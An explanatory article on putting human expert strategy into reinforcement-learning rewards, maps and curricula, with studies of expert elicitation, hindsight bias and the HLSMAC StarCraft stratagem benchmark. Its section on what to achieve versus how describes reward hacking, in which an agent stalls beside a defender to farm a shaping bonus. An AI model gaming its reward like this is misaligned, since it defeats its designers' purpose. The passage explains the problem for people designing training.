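# Building human expert strategy into the rewards and environments of learning agents

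## What does it mean to build human strategy into training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a simulated world with its own rules, starting positions and opponents, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The method is attractive for games, robots and simulated battles, where correct moves are hard to write down, because nobody has to show the agent a correct move.

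Still, people usually know something about the task. Officers know their army's doctrine (its official written guidance on carrying out operations), and chess players know that losing pieces tends to lose games. Here, human know-how means what people know about doing a task well, whether it comes from experts, doctrine, written history or recorded play. Building human strategy into training means putting some of that know-how into the agent's training setup. For example, a stratagem from a classical Chinese collection can become a game map, and a doctor's judgement can become a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for scoring an answer.

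Some human input is unavoidable. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that the reward function, the rule that produces the reward, must be specified, and that for now people write it. They also choose which actions the agent can take and how to describe each situation to it. They can decide how much strategy to add beyond this.

### A game with two squads

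In an invented game on a nine-by-nine board, a defending squad stands in the middle of the far edge, faces the near edge, and never moves or turns. The agent commands two squads, which start on the near edge. Each turn, a squad moves one square, waits, or attacks if it is next to the defender. Attacks succeed one time in ten from the front and six times in ten from either side. A squad whose attack fails leaves the game. The agent starts with no information about these odds.

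The state at any moment consists of where the squads stand, which of them survive, and what turn it is. An action is one set of orders. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, typically a neural network that gives every action a probability. An episode is one complete game, which ends when the agent beats the defender or loses both squads, or after forty turns. The reward is +1 for beating the defender, −1 for losing both squads, and 0 at all other times. Researchers call a reward sparse when it arrives only with the final outcome, as this one does.

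The agent learns to maximise the total reward of an episode, averaged over many episodes. Designers often discount later rewards, so that the total is

$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$

where $r_1$ is the reward on the first turn and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ a win on the tenth turn counts for about 0.63, and quick wins beat slow ones. The sums below use $\gamma = 1$, which makes all wins equal.

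At first the policy is close to random. In one common family of methods, the agent plays a batch of episodes, and the learning algorithm then makes actions that led to a higher total reward than usual more likely and those that led to a lower one less likely. The agent then plays another batch, and the process repeats.

In this game that procedure can go wrong early. An agent that makes two frontal attacks in a row wins 19 games in 100 and loses 81, for an average total of −0.62. With two side attacks it wins 84 and loses 16, for an average of +0.68. If it never attacks, it scores 0. An agent whose first attempts all happen to be frontal will therefore learn to stop attacking, and it may never discover that side attacks usually win.

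### Where "attack from the side" can enter

A human looking at the board would advise attacking from the side. A designer can build this advice into training in at least eight places.

| Place | What the designer does | What the agent can still discover |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pays a bonus for each turn a squad stands beside the defender | How to collect the most bonus, with or without a quick win |
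| Map | Puts a marsh in front of the defender and open ground on the flanks | Which flank to use and when, or a way through the marsh |
| Starting positions | Begins some games with a squad already beside the defender | Whether attacking from there pays, and how to get there from elsewhere |
| Scripted opponent (one that follows fixed rules and does not learn) | Makes the defender turn towards the nearest squad, which exposes a side to the other | How to lure the defender round, and any other hole in the script |
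| Winning condition | Counts a victory only if the last blow came from the side | Route and timing, but no alternative to flanking |
| Curriculum (a planned sequence of training situations) | Starts with easy flanking problems and makes them harder | Anything that works in the final stage, if early habits do not get in the way |
| Available actions | Deletes the frontal attack | Route and timing; a frontal attack stays out of reach even where it would be better |
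| Recorded human games | Has the agent first copy players who flanked | Improvements on those players, once trial and error takes over |

A new map, opponent or winning condition changes the game itself, so the best play in training may differ from the best play in the game the designer cares about. Different starting positions keep the rules the same but change which parts of the game the agent meets often. A curriculum can also vary the starting positions. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes a scheme by Florensa and colleagues that first places the agent near its goal and then gradually moves the starting point farther away. Under this scheme, a squad would begin one step from the defender's flank, later three steps away, and finally on the near edge.

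The list of actions needs the most care, because the agent cannot discover a missing action through trial and error. Taylor warns that including too many actions slows learning, while including too few can prevent the agent from reaching the best performance.

Robotics has the fullest account of these choices. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) uses the term "environment shaping" for everything designers do to make a task learnable. Its list adds two places to the table. The first is what the agent observes. In the squad game, the designer could give the policy the angle between each squad and the defender's front. The second is the condition for stopping early, such as ending the game whenever a squad steps in front of the defender. The paper also gives a standard for judging the designer's changes. If $f$ is the set of changes and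 $\pi_f$ is the best policy in the changed environment, the designer should look for the $f$ that maximises $J(\pi_f; E_{\text{test}})$, the policy's performance in the original task without those changes.

Park and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing one human design choice at a time to measure what it contributed. They did this for three simulated robots (a hand, a humanoid and a four-legged walker), retraining after each removal and testing in the unmodified task. Fourteen of the seventeen removals lowered the score and three raised it, so even choices made by experienced engineers can lower performance. The hand scored 38,777 with every human choice in place and 0 with a sparse reward. It scored 141,155 with one fixed goal instead of the designers' varied goals, presumably because the unmodified test also had a fixed goal.

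The places also interact, so advice that helps in one may fail once somebody changes another. Park and colleagues used Eureka, a program built on the language model GPT-4, to write parts of the setup for the four-legged robot. Its reward function scored 0.986, slightly above the human design's 0.973. When Eureka wrote the reward function and the observations together, the score fell to 0.196.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

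The reward function defines the agent's goal. "Attack from the side" is advice on how to achieve it, but once designers add that advice to the reward function, the agent cannot distinguish it from the goal.

Suppose the designer pays 0.05 for each turn that a squad spends beside the defender. This is reward shaping, the practice of adding reward for intermediate events or states to guide learning. Two squads that walk to the flanks and stand there for thirty turns collect 2 × 30 × 0.05 = 3.0, three times the value of winning. Victory ends the game and the payments with it. The highest total goes to a policy that waits beside the defender until the last turns and only then attacks. A smaller bonus does not cure this, since waiting costs nothing in this game and any payment makes it worthwhile. The tactic has become a goal in itself. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which an agent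 earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. (Designers can avoid the problem by paying only for changes in a potential function, a score for how promising a state is.)

Now suppose the designer leaves the reward at +1 and −1 but starts half the games with a squad already beside the defender. Random play soon produces side attacks. These win more often than they lose, so the agent becomes more likely to choose them. If the adviser were wrong and side attacks usually lost, the same games would make the agent less likely to choose them. The new starting positions don't change the best policy, because the best move in a given state doesn't depend on how the squads got there. The tactic therefore remains a suggestion, though a designer can push it too hard. If every game began on the flank, the agent would get no practice at approaching the defender and would rarely, if ever,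 attack from the front.

Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) tested this contrast in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their small grid worlds, the agent has to pick up an axe and catch a deer, and it receives a reward of 100 for each completed task. Some agents trained with reward shaping, such as a penalty that grew with the distance to the next subgoal. Others trained in a friendlier world, which at first also held tame deer that walked towards the agent. As the agent ate the tame deer, only shy ones remained, so the task grew harder by itself. All agents then faced the original task, without tame deer or extra reward. The agents trained in friendlier worlds did better on all the tasks tested, most clearly on hunting and on a factory task with helpful workers. Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the gap to shaped rewards changing which policy was best.

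These agents learned in one continuous run without resets, which is harder than the usual series of separate episodes, so the size of the advantage may not carry over. Randomness in the environment, such as deer that wander about, also helped a great deal. In one comparison, it raised success on the test tasks from 0% to 70%. A gain after a change to the environment is therefore weak evidence that the advice behind the change was good, because the change may simply have exposed the agent to more of the world.

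The line between what an agent should achieve and how it should achieve it also depends on the agent's purpose. An army that wants a simulated enemy for its exercises gets little from an opponent that wins by a trick no human commander would try. If the enemy is supposed to flank because real enemies flank, flanking is part of what the designer wants, so rewarding it makes sense.

### Why designers do it

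The most common reason to build human strategy into training is sparse reward. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) explains that an agent that gets 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else must reach the goal by random exploration before it receives any signal. That exploration takes a lot of computation. If each squad has five possible orders per turn, the squad game has about 95 trillion possible sequences of orders for the first ten turns, and serious strategy games have far more.

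Silva and Gombolay (2021), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, turned a person's if-then rules directly into the starting weights of a neural network and measured how much this head start helped in StarCraft II, a video game about managing an economy and fighting a war. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, a rule such as "if the cart is right of centre, move left" becomes a probability of moving left that depends on the cart's position. When the cart is two units to the right, for example, the network moves left with probability 0.88. Training can then adjust how the probability changes with position. In the full StarCraft game, the rules alone won 14.1% of games against the easiest built-in opponent and 10.7% against the "hard" one. After training, the agent won 100% against the easiest opponent and 26% against the "hard" one.

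No other agent in the comparison won a game, even against the easiest opponent. Two of these agents had the same human rules. One imitated them before learning from reward, and the other used them only to structure its network. For this game, at least, how the rules were built into an agent mattered as much as having them.

The advisers need not be experts. Silva and Gombolay also had fifteen people, mostly computer science students, assemble rules for two drones that track wildfires. Before training, agents that started from these rules had a median score of −23, against −87 for agents with a random start (closer to zero is better). After training, the scores were −7.9 and −52, so the rules were a useful starting point that learning improved on.

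Designers may also want an agent that people can understand. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (Myne, Leahy and Soklaski, 2022), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argues that systems trained on data alone often lack explainability and reliability, which are especially important in military use. Models built on expert knowledge can give answers that a person can trace. An agent that starts from readable rules has some of this advantage, but it becomes harder to understand as training changes the rules.

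### When the advice is wrong

Advice can be wrong. Suppose flank attacks in the squad game succeeded one time in ten and frontal attacks six times in ten. An agent that practised from the flank could learn from its losses, but an agent with no frontal attack among its actions could never correct the mistake.

Expert strategy can also be incomplete. Generals who recommend a flank attack usually assume that something holds the enemy's attention in front. If the defender turns its shield toward the nearest squad, a lone squad attacking from the side still faces the shield. One squad has to pin the defender while another goes around, but the advice to "attack from the side" doesn't mention the pinning squad. An agent rewarded only for winning has a reason to learn to use both.

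Some expert advice works only in settings like the one it came from. Advice to attack an enemy's flanks, for example, is no use in a narrow pass, where the flanks can't be reached. An agent can also learn less than the designer thinks. On a single fixed map, memorising a list of moves works as well as learning to flank. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025), a paper on controlling power grids, cites earlier work on agents that memorise action sequences in this way. The remedy proposed there is to keep training and test situations strictly separate.

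The harm from bad advice seems to vary with the task. Silva and Gombolay corrupted their own rules by reversing a share of the numbers in the starting network. In a StarCraft exercise about hunting down small enemy units, agents averaged 8.9 with the intact rules, 4.1 with about 15% of the numbers reversed, and −1.3 from a random start, so damaged advice was still much better than none. In a moon-landing game, the corrupted rules did no better than a random start. Random reversals are a milder test than a mistaken doctrine, which is wrong in a consistent direction. An agent that follows such a doctrine may seldom encounter the situations that would expose the error.

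Myne and colleagues list this risk among the drawbacks of knowledge-based models. They say that designing a model by hand creates many opportunities for bias and can even prevent new insights. They also find opportunities for bias in systems that learn from data alone. Silva and Gombolay concede that their agents favour the actions a person chose in advance and may miss the intricacies of a complex task. They defend their approach on practical grounds, because the alternative is years of computing with random exploration, which many researchers lack the resources for.

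## How reliable is the strategy that experts and histories hand down?

The people who wrote Silva and Gombolay's if-then rules could state what they knew, but many experts can't. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people can do or recognise without being able to state it, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to give the rule that connects steering to balance.

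Tacit knowledge caused trouble for the builders of expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned from hundreds of rules supplied by specialists such as doctors and chemists. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, called the problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Computers applied the rules quickly, but getting them from a specialist took months. A designer who wants to put a commander's judgement into a game map or a reward function also has to get the commander to explain it first.

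### What surgeons leave out

Some of the clearest measurements come from surgery, where researchers can list the steps of a procedure and count how many a surgeon mentions. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. A researcher then interviewed each surgeon in detail and used the answers to make a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as how hard one can push without causing harm. The team compared the films with these lists.

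The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps, explained how to carry out 50%, and described 43% of the decisions. The other two explained how to carry out 30% and 26% of the steps and described 25% and 38% of the decisions. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to long practice, which makes a skill so automatic that the expert loses conscious access to its parts.

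The lists in that study came from the same three surgeons and a single interviewer, so they may have gaps or quirks. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a better check, in which three additional surgeons helped establish the reference list. The three surgeons who taught the procedure, an emergency cut into the front of the neck to open an airway, left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) found that trauma surgeons left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions when they explained, without help, how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh.

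These samples are tiny, and surgery, unlike battle planning, depends on manual skill. Staff officers routinely argue about plans in words, so they may leave out less. The missing decisions should still concern designers, because decisions often include the conditions under which a step makes sense. The need for a pinning squad is one such condition, and an expert who checks for it automatically may never mention it.

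### How interviewers recover tacit knowledge

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recording what experts do and the thinking behind it. An analyst typically begins with manuals, case reports and films of the task, then decides what form the result should take, such as a checklist or a table of decisions. The analyst then interviews experts for the details, checks their answers against observation and other experts, and rewrites the material for the people who will use it.

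The critical decision method is one such interview. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, developed it with colleagues in the 1980s, at first with commanders of fire crews. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, present it as an extension of an older method, the critical incident technique. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US health-research agency, gives the older method's sequence of account, timeline, selected moments and probing questions. With Klein's additions, an interview runs roughly as follows:

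1. The expert chooses a real and unusual incident in which their own judgement made a difference.
2. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer repeats it back for correction.
3. Together they build a timeline of what happened and what the expert noticed and thought at each point.
4. They mark the moments at which the expert made a decision or came to see the situation differently.
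5. At each of these moments the interviewer asks what the expert saw, what they wanted to achieve, and which other actions they considered.
6. The interviewer changes the story and asks, for instance, what a beginner would have done or what the expert would have done without a particular clue.

A tank commander might say that he called off a flank attack because it "felt wrong". Further questions might reveal that the road was empty at an hour when farmers normally used it. A designer can build an empty road into a simulation but can't use the feeling alone.

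The approach has had successes. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Interviews about particular babies brought out a range of signs. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Trainees also seem to benefit from such material. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on cognitive task analysis raised learning by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect.

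But interviews don't recover everything. In the airway study, questioning raised the share of steps that surgeons described from 44% to 66%, which left a third missing. Clark and colleagues judged the interview method about 70% more complete and accurate than unaided description, but only one of their ten surgeons went through it, and that surgeon may have been better at explaining. Interviews are also slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of effort.

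Choosing whom to interview is also difficult. Klein and MacGregor note that the best people are often too busy, that some skilled people dislike talking about their work, and that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill.

### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

An expert can also explain a belief perfectly and still be wrong. Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who studied the successes of experts, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must contain reliable clues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They add that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

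Firefighting and much of medicine meet both conditions reasonably well. Long-term political forecasting fails the first, because events are too unpredictable for anyone to learn much from experience. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as settings where the best moves reliably improve the chances of success but can't guarantee it.

Experts also need enough practice and accurate feedback to learn which strategies work. A professional StarCraft player may finish thousands of games and learns the result of each one within the hour. A general may command in a handful of large battles and wait months to learn whether a decision was sound. Exercises add practice, but the feedback comes from umpires and the rules of the exercise. If the umpires believe in flank attacks, officers who flank will win and grow more certain that flanking works. Kahneman and Klein repeat a medical case of such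 misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues to check his hunches and never washing his hands.

Professionals also tend to be better at some parts of their work than others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Their examples include auditors, who may judge accounts well but signs of fraud badly. By the same reasoning, an officer who places a company well on a ridge may have no special insight into how a campaign will unfold. Designers would do best to ask experts about decisions they have made often and whose results they saw.

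### Reading history with the ending known

Historians have a different problem, because they know who won. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff tested how knowing the outcome affects judgement. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the British officers were used to the plains and "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

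One group read the passage without an ending and put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. Other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of four outcomes as true. Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff also used three other stories, and in all 24 comparisons people rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

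The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the importance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A designer who reads about a famous victory has likewise been told who won, and is likely to build in whichever move the outcome makes look decisive.

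Fischhoff acknowledges that an outcome can be informative, so people who know it aren't necessarily mistaken to give it a higher probability. In a second experiment he therefore asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the result. The average effect across the four stories fell only from 10.8 to 9.2 points. It almost disappeared in the Gurkha story, where students who had read of a British victory put its chance at 29.8%, against 29.4% for those who had read no ending. Fischhoff attributes this exception to sampling error. His subjects were students with a single paragraph to go on, and a historian who compares letters and orders from before the battle has a better chance of recovering what the commanders knew.

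### The missing defeats

Histories can make a strategy look more reliable than it was, because chroniclers like to record clever victories. Suppose a ruse wins 40 of 100 battles, and chroniclers record 36 of the 40 wins but only 12 of the 60 losses. A later reader finds 48 battles, 36 of them victories, and concludes that the ruse works 75% of the time. Reading more carefully can't correct this, because the missing battles were never written down, and more chronicles of the same kind would have the same gap.

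In general, if a tactic wins with probability $p$, and chroniclers record a share $a$ of its wins and a share $b$ of its losses, the success rate in the records is

$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$

With $p = 0.4$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, this gives 0.75. If chroniclers treated every tactic alike, all the rates would be wrong but the better tactic would still come out ahead. The order can reverse when they find some victories duller than others:

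| Tactic | Battles won | Wins recorded | Losses recorded | Success rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruse | 40 of 100 | 36 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 75% |
| Plain assault | 50 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 67% |

A designer who relied on these records would build in the ruse, although the plain assault wins more often.

### Who wrote the Chinese classics?

Collections of stratagems contain advice and a few successful examples but no count of failures, so their reliability is especially hard to judge. Their origins are also hard to establish. Tradition credits *The Art of War* to Sun Tzu, or Master Sun, a general of about 500 BC. The *Zuo Commentary*, the main chronicle of the period, doesn't mention him, even though it covers the war in which he supposedly served. *The Rules of Victorious Warriors* (van Emde Boas and van Emde Boas - Lubsen) explains that readers also used to confuse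 him with Sun Bin, a strategist of the fourth century BC. In 1972 archaeologists opened a tomb at Yinqueshan and found two separate texts, one for each name.

The two writers, a mathematician and a computer scientist who rely on translations, take the find as conclusive evidence of two authors some 160 years apart. It certainly shows that the books are separate, but not that a general called Sun wrote the older one. Van Emde Boas and van Emde Boas - Lubsen themselves report that the military equipment in the text points to a written version from the Warring States period, which they date to 476–221 BC, and that scholars still argue about the dating. Later readers have also altered the wording. The pair trace a popular version of one line, which says that victorious warriors win first and then go to war, to a Song dynasty commentator some fifteen centuries later.

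Even less is certain about the *Thirty-Six Stratagems*, a list of short sayings such as "besiege Wei to rescue Zhao", which means attacking something the enemy must go back and defend. A history from the sixth century AD mentions thirty-six stratagems, of which running away is the best, but the number may have just meant "many". The author of the surviving text is unknown, and scholars usually date it to the Ming or Qing dynasty, between the fourteenth and early twentieth centuries. By the usual account, it became widely known only after a manuscript turned up in Shaanxi province in 1941.

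Some of the stories attached to the sayings are probably fiction. In the best-known "empty fort" story, the commander Zhuge Liang has too few soldiers to defend a city, so he opens the gates and calmly plays a zither. His opponent, Sima Yi, suspects an ambush and retreats. Pei Songzhi, who annotated the official history of the period in the fifth century, rejected the story, arguing that Sima Yi was elsewhere at the time.

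A tactic can be good even if its author is unknown and its best example never happened. Researchers who have built StarCraft maps from these stratagems can test whether the stratagems work in the game. The age and fame of the texts are little evidence of whether a tactic works.

### Schlieffen and Cannae

A well-documented battle can also mislead. At Cannae in southern Italy, in 216 BC, Hannibal's army of about 50,000 destroyed a much larger Roman one. His centre gave ground and drew the Romans forward. His infantry on both flanks then turned inwards, and his cavalry closed the gap behind them.

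Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff from 1891 to 1905, came to see Cannae as a model for modern war. In essays he wrote in retirement, he argued that an army could still win a battle of annihilation with Hannibal's plan. His 1905 memorandum on war with France proposed sending a huge right wing through the Low Countries and behind the French armies. His successor used a modified version in August 1914, and it failed at the Marne within six weeks.

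Conditions in 1914 were different from those at Cannae. Hannibal's wings had a short distance to cover, and the Romans had no time to respond. In 1914 the German right wing marched hundreds of kilometres on foot, away from its own railways, while the French moved troops by train towards Paris and struck the exposed German flank. Cannae was also an odd model for winning a war, since Rome raised new armies and eventually defeated Carthage.

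Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on Cannae. Gerhard Ritter, who published the memorandum in 1956, considered the plan a reckless gamble. Jehuda Wallach traced German failures in both world wars to a dogma of annihilation that he associated with Schlieffen. Terence Zuber has argued since 1999 that there was no Schlieffen plan at all, and that the memorandum was a case for a larger army. Historians including Terence Holmes and Annika Mombauer reject his view. The essays came after the memorandum, which also weakens the link to Cannae. A sweep around one flank looks less like Hannibal's double envelopment than like Leuthen, where Frederick the Great concentrated his attack on one Austrian wing in 1757.

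Schlieffen himself wrote that a perfect Cannae needs a Hannibal on one side and a Varro, the defeated Roman commander, on the other. German forces came close to one days before the Marne, when they surrounded much of a Russian army at Tannenberg. There they had the advantage of railways and could read Russian radio messages. The broad idea of encirclement was still useful after two thousand years, but whether it worked depended on details that the diagram of Cannae leaves out.

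### Ways of checking the advice

Armies revise the strategy they hand down. After the First World War, Hans von Seeckt had more than 400 German officers study its lessons, and the army rewrote its manuals. Such revision can catch errors that a single expert would miss, although knowing how the war ended may bias the officers' judgment. The French army studied the same war, adopted a doctrine of slow, centrally controlled battle, and lost to Germany in six weeks in 1940.

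Designers can compare accounts from several experts. If three surgeons each left out 73% of the decisions independently of one another, all three would omit a given decision only 39% of the time. The real overlap is probably larger, because people with similar training tend to do the same things automatically. Larger groups are feasible. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a study in which 102 anaesthetists worked through simulated emergencies and then gave interviews. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may avoid contradicting one another for professional reasons, so it helps to question them separately.

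Another option is to study what experts choose instead of what they say. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, who had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from the results of a personality test. He fitted a separate simple formula to predict each clinician's verdicts. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because people, unlike a formula, judge similar cases differently from one day to the next. Turning an expert's know-how into a fixed rule can therefore improve it, at least where the rule captures what the expert responds to.

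Unlike the historical record, a simulator can play the ruse from the chronicles 1,000 times and count every defeat. Its estimate will usually fall within about three percentage points of the true 40% success rate. It can also replay the same battles with a plain assault. But the results are only as accurate as the simulator's rules. If a designer takes the ruse's odds of success from the chronicles, the simulator will reproduce the chroniclers' 75%.

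One remedy is to vary the doubtful numbers and see when the advice stops working. In the squad game, somebody chose the six-in-ten success rate for side attacks. If the rate is $q$, two side attacks earn an average total of $1 - 2(1-q)^2$, which is above zero whenever $q$ exceeds about 0.29. To recommend attacking from the side over never attacking, the designer only needs to know that $q$ is above that threshold.

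## How does a historical stratagem become a training environment?

A simulator can test a stratagem fairly only if the designer hasn't already written the result into its rules. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns twelve of the *Thirty-Six Stratagems*, a collection of Chinese sayings of uncertain date and authorship, into StarCraft II maps. The maps form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing learning algorithms. They are meant to require a plan, whereas an older StarCraft benchmark, SMAC, mostly tests the control of individual soldiers, such as when to shoot and when to step back.

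### From a saying to a map

The team started with the texts of the stratagems, videos of people using them in StarCraft, and data about the game. They chose stratagems that the game could express, wrote a storyline for each, and built it as a map in the StarCraft II Editor. They then tested and revised each map until it captured the stratagem.

The scenarios use four main design elements. The terrain is larger than in SMAC, about 80 by 80 squares instead of 32 by 32, with hills and narrow passes taken from official maps, so an army can take a detour. Some units have special abilities, such as burrowing underground or creating illusory soldiers. Triggers, which are rules of the form "when this happens, do that", control the enemy. The winning conditions vary, and a player can often win by destroying one important building.

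"Besiege Wei to rescue Zhao" needs no special abilities, so it shows the other three clearly. The saying comes from a war of 354–353 BC. The state of Wei was besieging the capital of Zhao, and Qi sent an army to help Zhao. The Qi army threatened Wei's own capital instead of attacking the besiegers. The Wei army hurried home, and the Qi army ambushed it on the way.

| In the story | On the map |
|---|---|
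| Wei besieges Zhao's capital | Eight Hellions (fast armed buggies) and six Marines (riflemen) attack the player's undefended main building, the Nexus |
| Qi's army is elsewhere | The player's seven Zealots, who fight hand to hand, start in another corner |
| The besiegers are too strong to attack directly | The Zealots can't reach the Nexus in time, and would probably lose if they did |
| A threat to Wei's capital draws its army home | When the Zealots approach the enemy's Command Center, a trigger sends every enemy unit back |
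| The tired army is easy to ambush | Hellions are faster than Marines, so the enemy comes back in separate groups |
| Zhao is saved | The player wins by destroying the Command Center or all enemy units, and loses if the Nexus falls or all the Zealots die |

Each unit has its own learning agent, and all the agents learn from a shared reward, without being told about Wei or Zhao. They receive 200 points for a victory. They also gain points for damaging enemies and 10 for each one they kill, and lose points at half those rates for damage and deaths on their own side.

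### What the agents achieved

Hong and colleagues trained 21 algorithms on each map for two million steps, using the algorithms' default settings. Only 54 of the 252 pairs of algorithm and map produced any wins. Nineteen of those 54 were on a single map, "Kill with a borrowed sword", and no algorithm won on four of the other maps. On the Wei and Zhao map, dTAPE won all of its test games, ResZ won 78%, CWQMIX won 1%, and the other 18 algorithms won none.

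Default settings make the comparison simple, but they also make failure hard to interpret, because an algorithm with no wins may need different settings or longer training. Two training runs of the same algorithm can also end very differently by chance. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, adds runs with different random starts for the better-performing algorithms.

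The reward may have caused some of the failures. The map "To catch something, first let it go" gives the player 24 Zerglings, which are small, fast attackers, against a line of Marines and dug-in tanks. The tanks leave their positions only after killing at least three Zerglings, so the player has to sacrifice some. The reward subtracts 15 points for three deaths, plus a penalty for the damage, before the agents gain anything. A human player won an example game on this map with a third of the Zerglings still alive. None of the algorithms won, and each kept at least 95% of its Zerglings alive on average.

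Much the same happened on "Lure the tiger down the mountain", where the enemy leaves its base only after one of the player's units dies. The designers nevertheless kept a penalty for losing units in the reward. Victory is worth far more than the penalty, so the sacrifice is still the best plan, but the agents have to incur the penalty many times before they can learn this. Nineteen of the 21 algorithms lost almost no units and never won, much like the squads that learned never to attack because their first attempts had gone badly.

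Hong and colleagues also tried agents that ran on GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. Instead of training on the maps, these agents received the stratagem in a prompt. One prompt, for example, included an instruction to use "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao" and the enemy base's location at the bottom right. The agents failed on all twelve maps. They sometimes described the right idea, as when an agent on one map wrote that it could use buildings to block and trap the enemy, but they couldn't turn such ideas into a working series of orders. GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper appeared, so its failure is weak evidence about newer models.

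### Did the winners learn the stratagem?

An agent can win on one of these maps without using the map's stratagem. In "Secretly march to Chencang", four enemy Hellbats with flamethrowers advance on the player's base. To follow the stratagem, the player's sixteen Zerglings should hide underground or take another route, and then attack the enemy's base. The algorithm RIIT won 93% of its games, but the replay shows its Zerglings fighting the Hellbats directly. A few acted as decoys while most of the others attacked one Hellbat at a time, and then they went on to the enemy base.

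Hong and colleagues count this as winning without the stratagem, which is correct under their description of the solution. But the full saying describes openly repairing the mountain roads as a decoy while secretly marching through Chencang. RIIT's decoys arguably kept part of the original stratagem that the expected solution leaves out. Whether an agent "used the stratagem" therefore depends on which part of the story the designer treats as essential.

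Using the right ability is also poor evidence that an algorithm has used the stratagem. In "Kill with a borrowed sword", the player has an Infestor, a unit that can briefly control an enemy. It should seize the Colossus, the enemy's strongest machine, and use it to attack the other enemies. Twenty of the 21 algorithms averaged exactly one use of this ability per game, and the other averaged nearly one, but their win rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The count doesn't show which enemy the Infestor seized or whether the captured unit did anything useful.

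To see more than the win rate, Hong and colleagues added five measures:

- how often the player's units come close to an important target
- how directly they move towards it
- how often they use special abilities
- how much damage they do to the target
- what share of them survive

The measure of direction compares a unit's whole movement, $\vec{v}$, from its starting point to its final position, with the path $\vec{t}$ from its starting point to the target:

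$\frac{\vec{v} \cdot \vec{t}}{|\vec{t}|^2}$

A unit that ends at the target scores 1, and one that ends where it began scores 0. The direction and closeness measures may therefore miss a good feint on the map "Clamour in the east, attack in the west". The expected solution there is for two transport aircraft to pretend to attack the enemy's main base, so that the defenders leave the second base open. In the human player's example, the player won although the aircraft scored 0 on both measures. A feint that stops short of the base and then turns back would produce exactly these scores.

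People and algorithms differ most clearly in how often they use abilities in the scenario "Shut the door to catch the thief". Five Marines stand on high ground behind three Supply Depots, buildings that can sink into the ground to open a path. Eight enemy Zerglings wait outside. The player should lower a depot, let the Zerglings run in, and raise it again before they can escape. The human player lowered a depot once and raised it once. Eleven of the algorithms used these abilities more than 100 times per game, and two of those used them 600 times.

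Hong and colleagues conclude that the algorithms used the depots without clear intent. That is likely true of the ones that never won. But neither the game nor the reward penalizes moving a depot, so training doesn't discourage needless moves. dTAPE, the most successful algorithm on this map, won 84% of its games and averaged 31 uses. It may have learned to trap the Zerglings and also moved the depots when it didn't need to.

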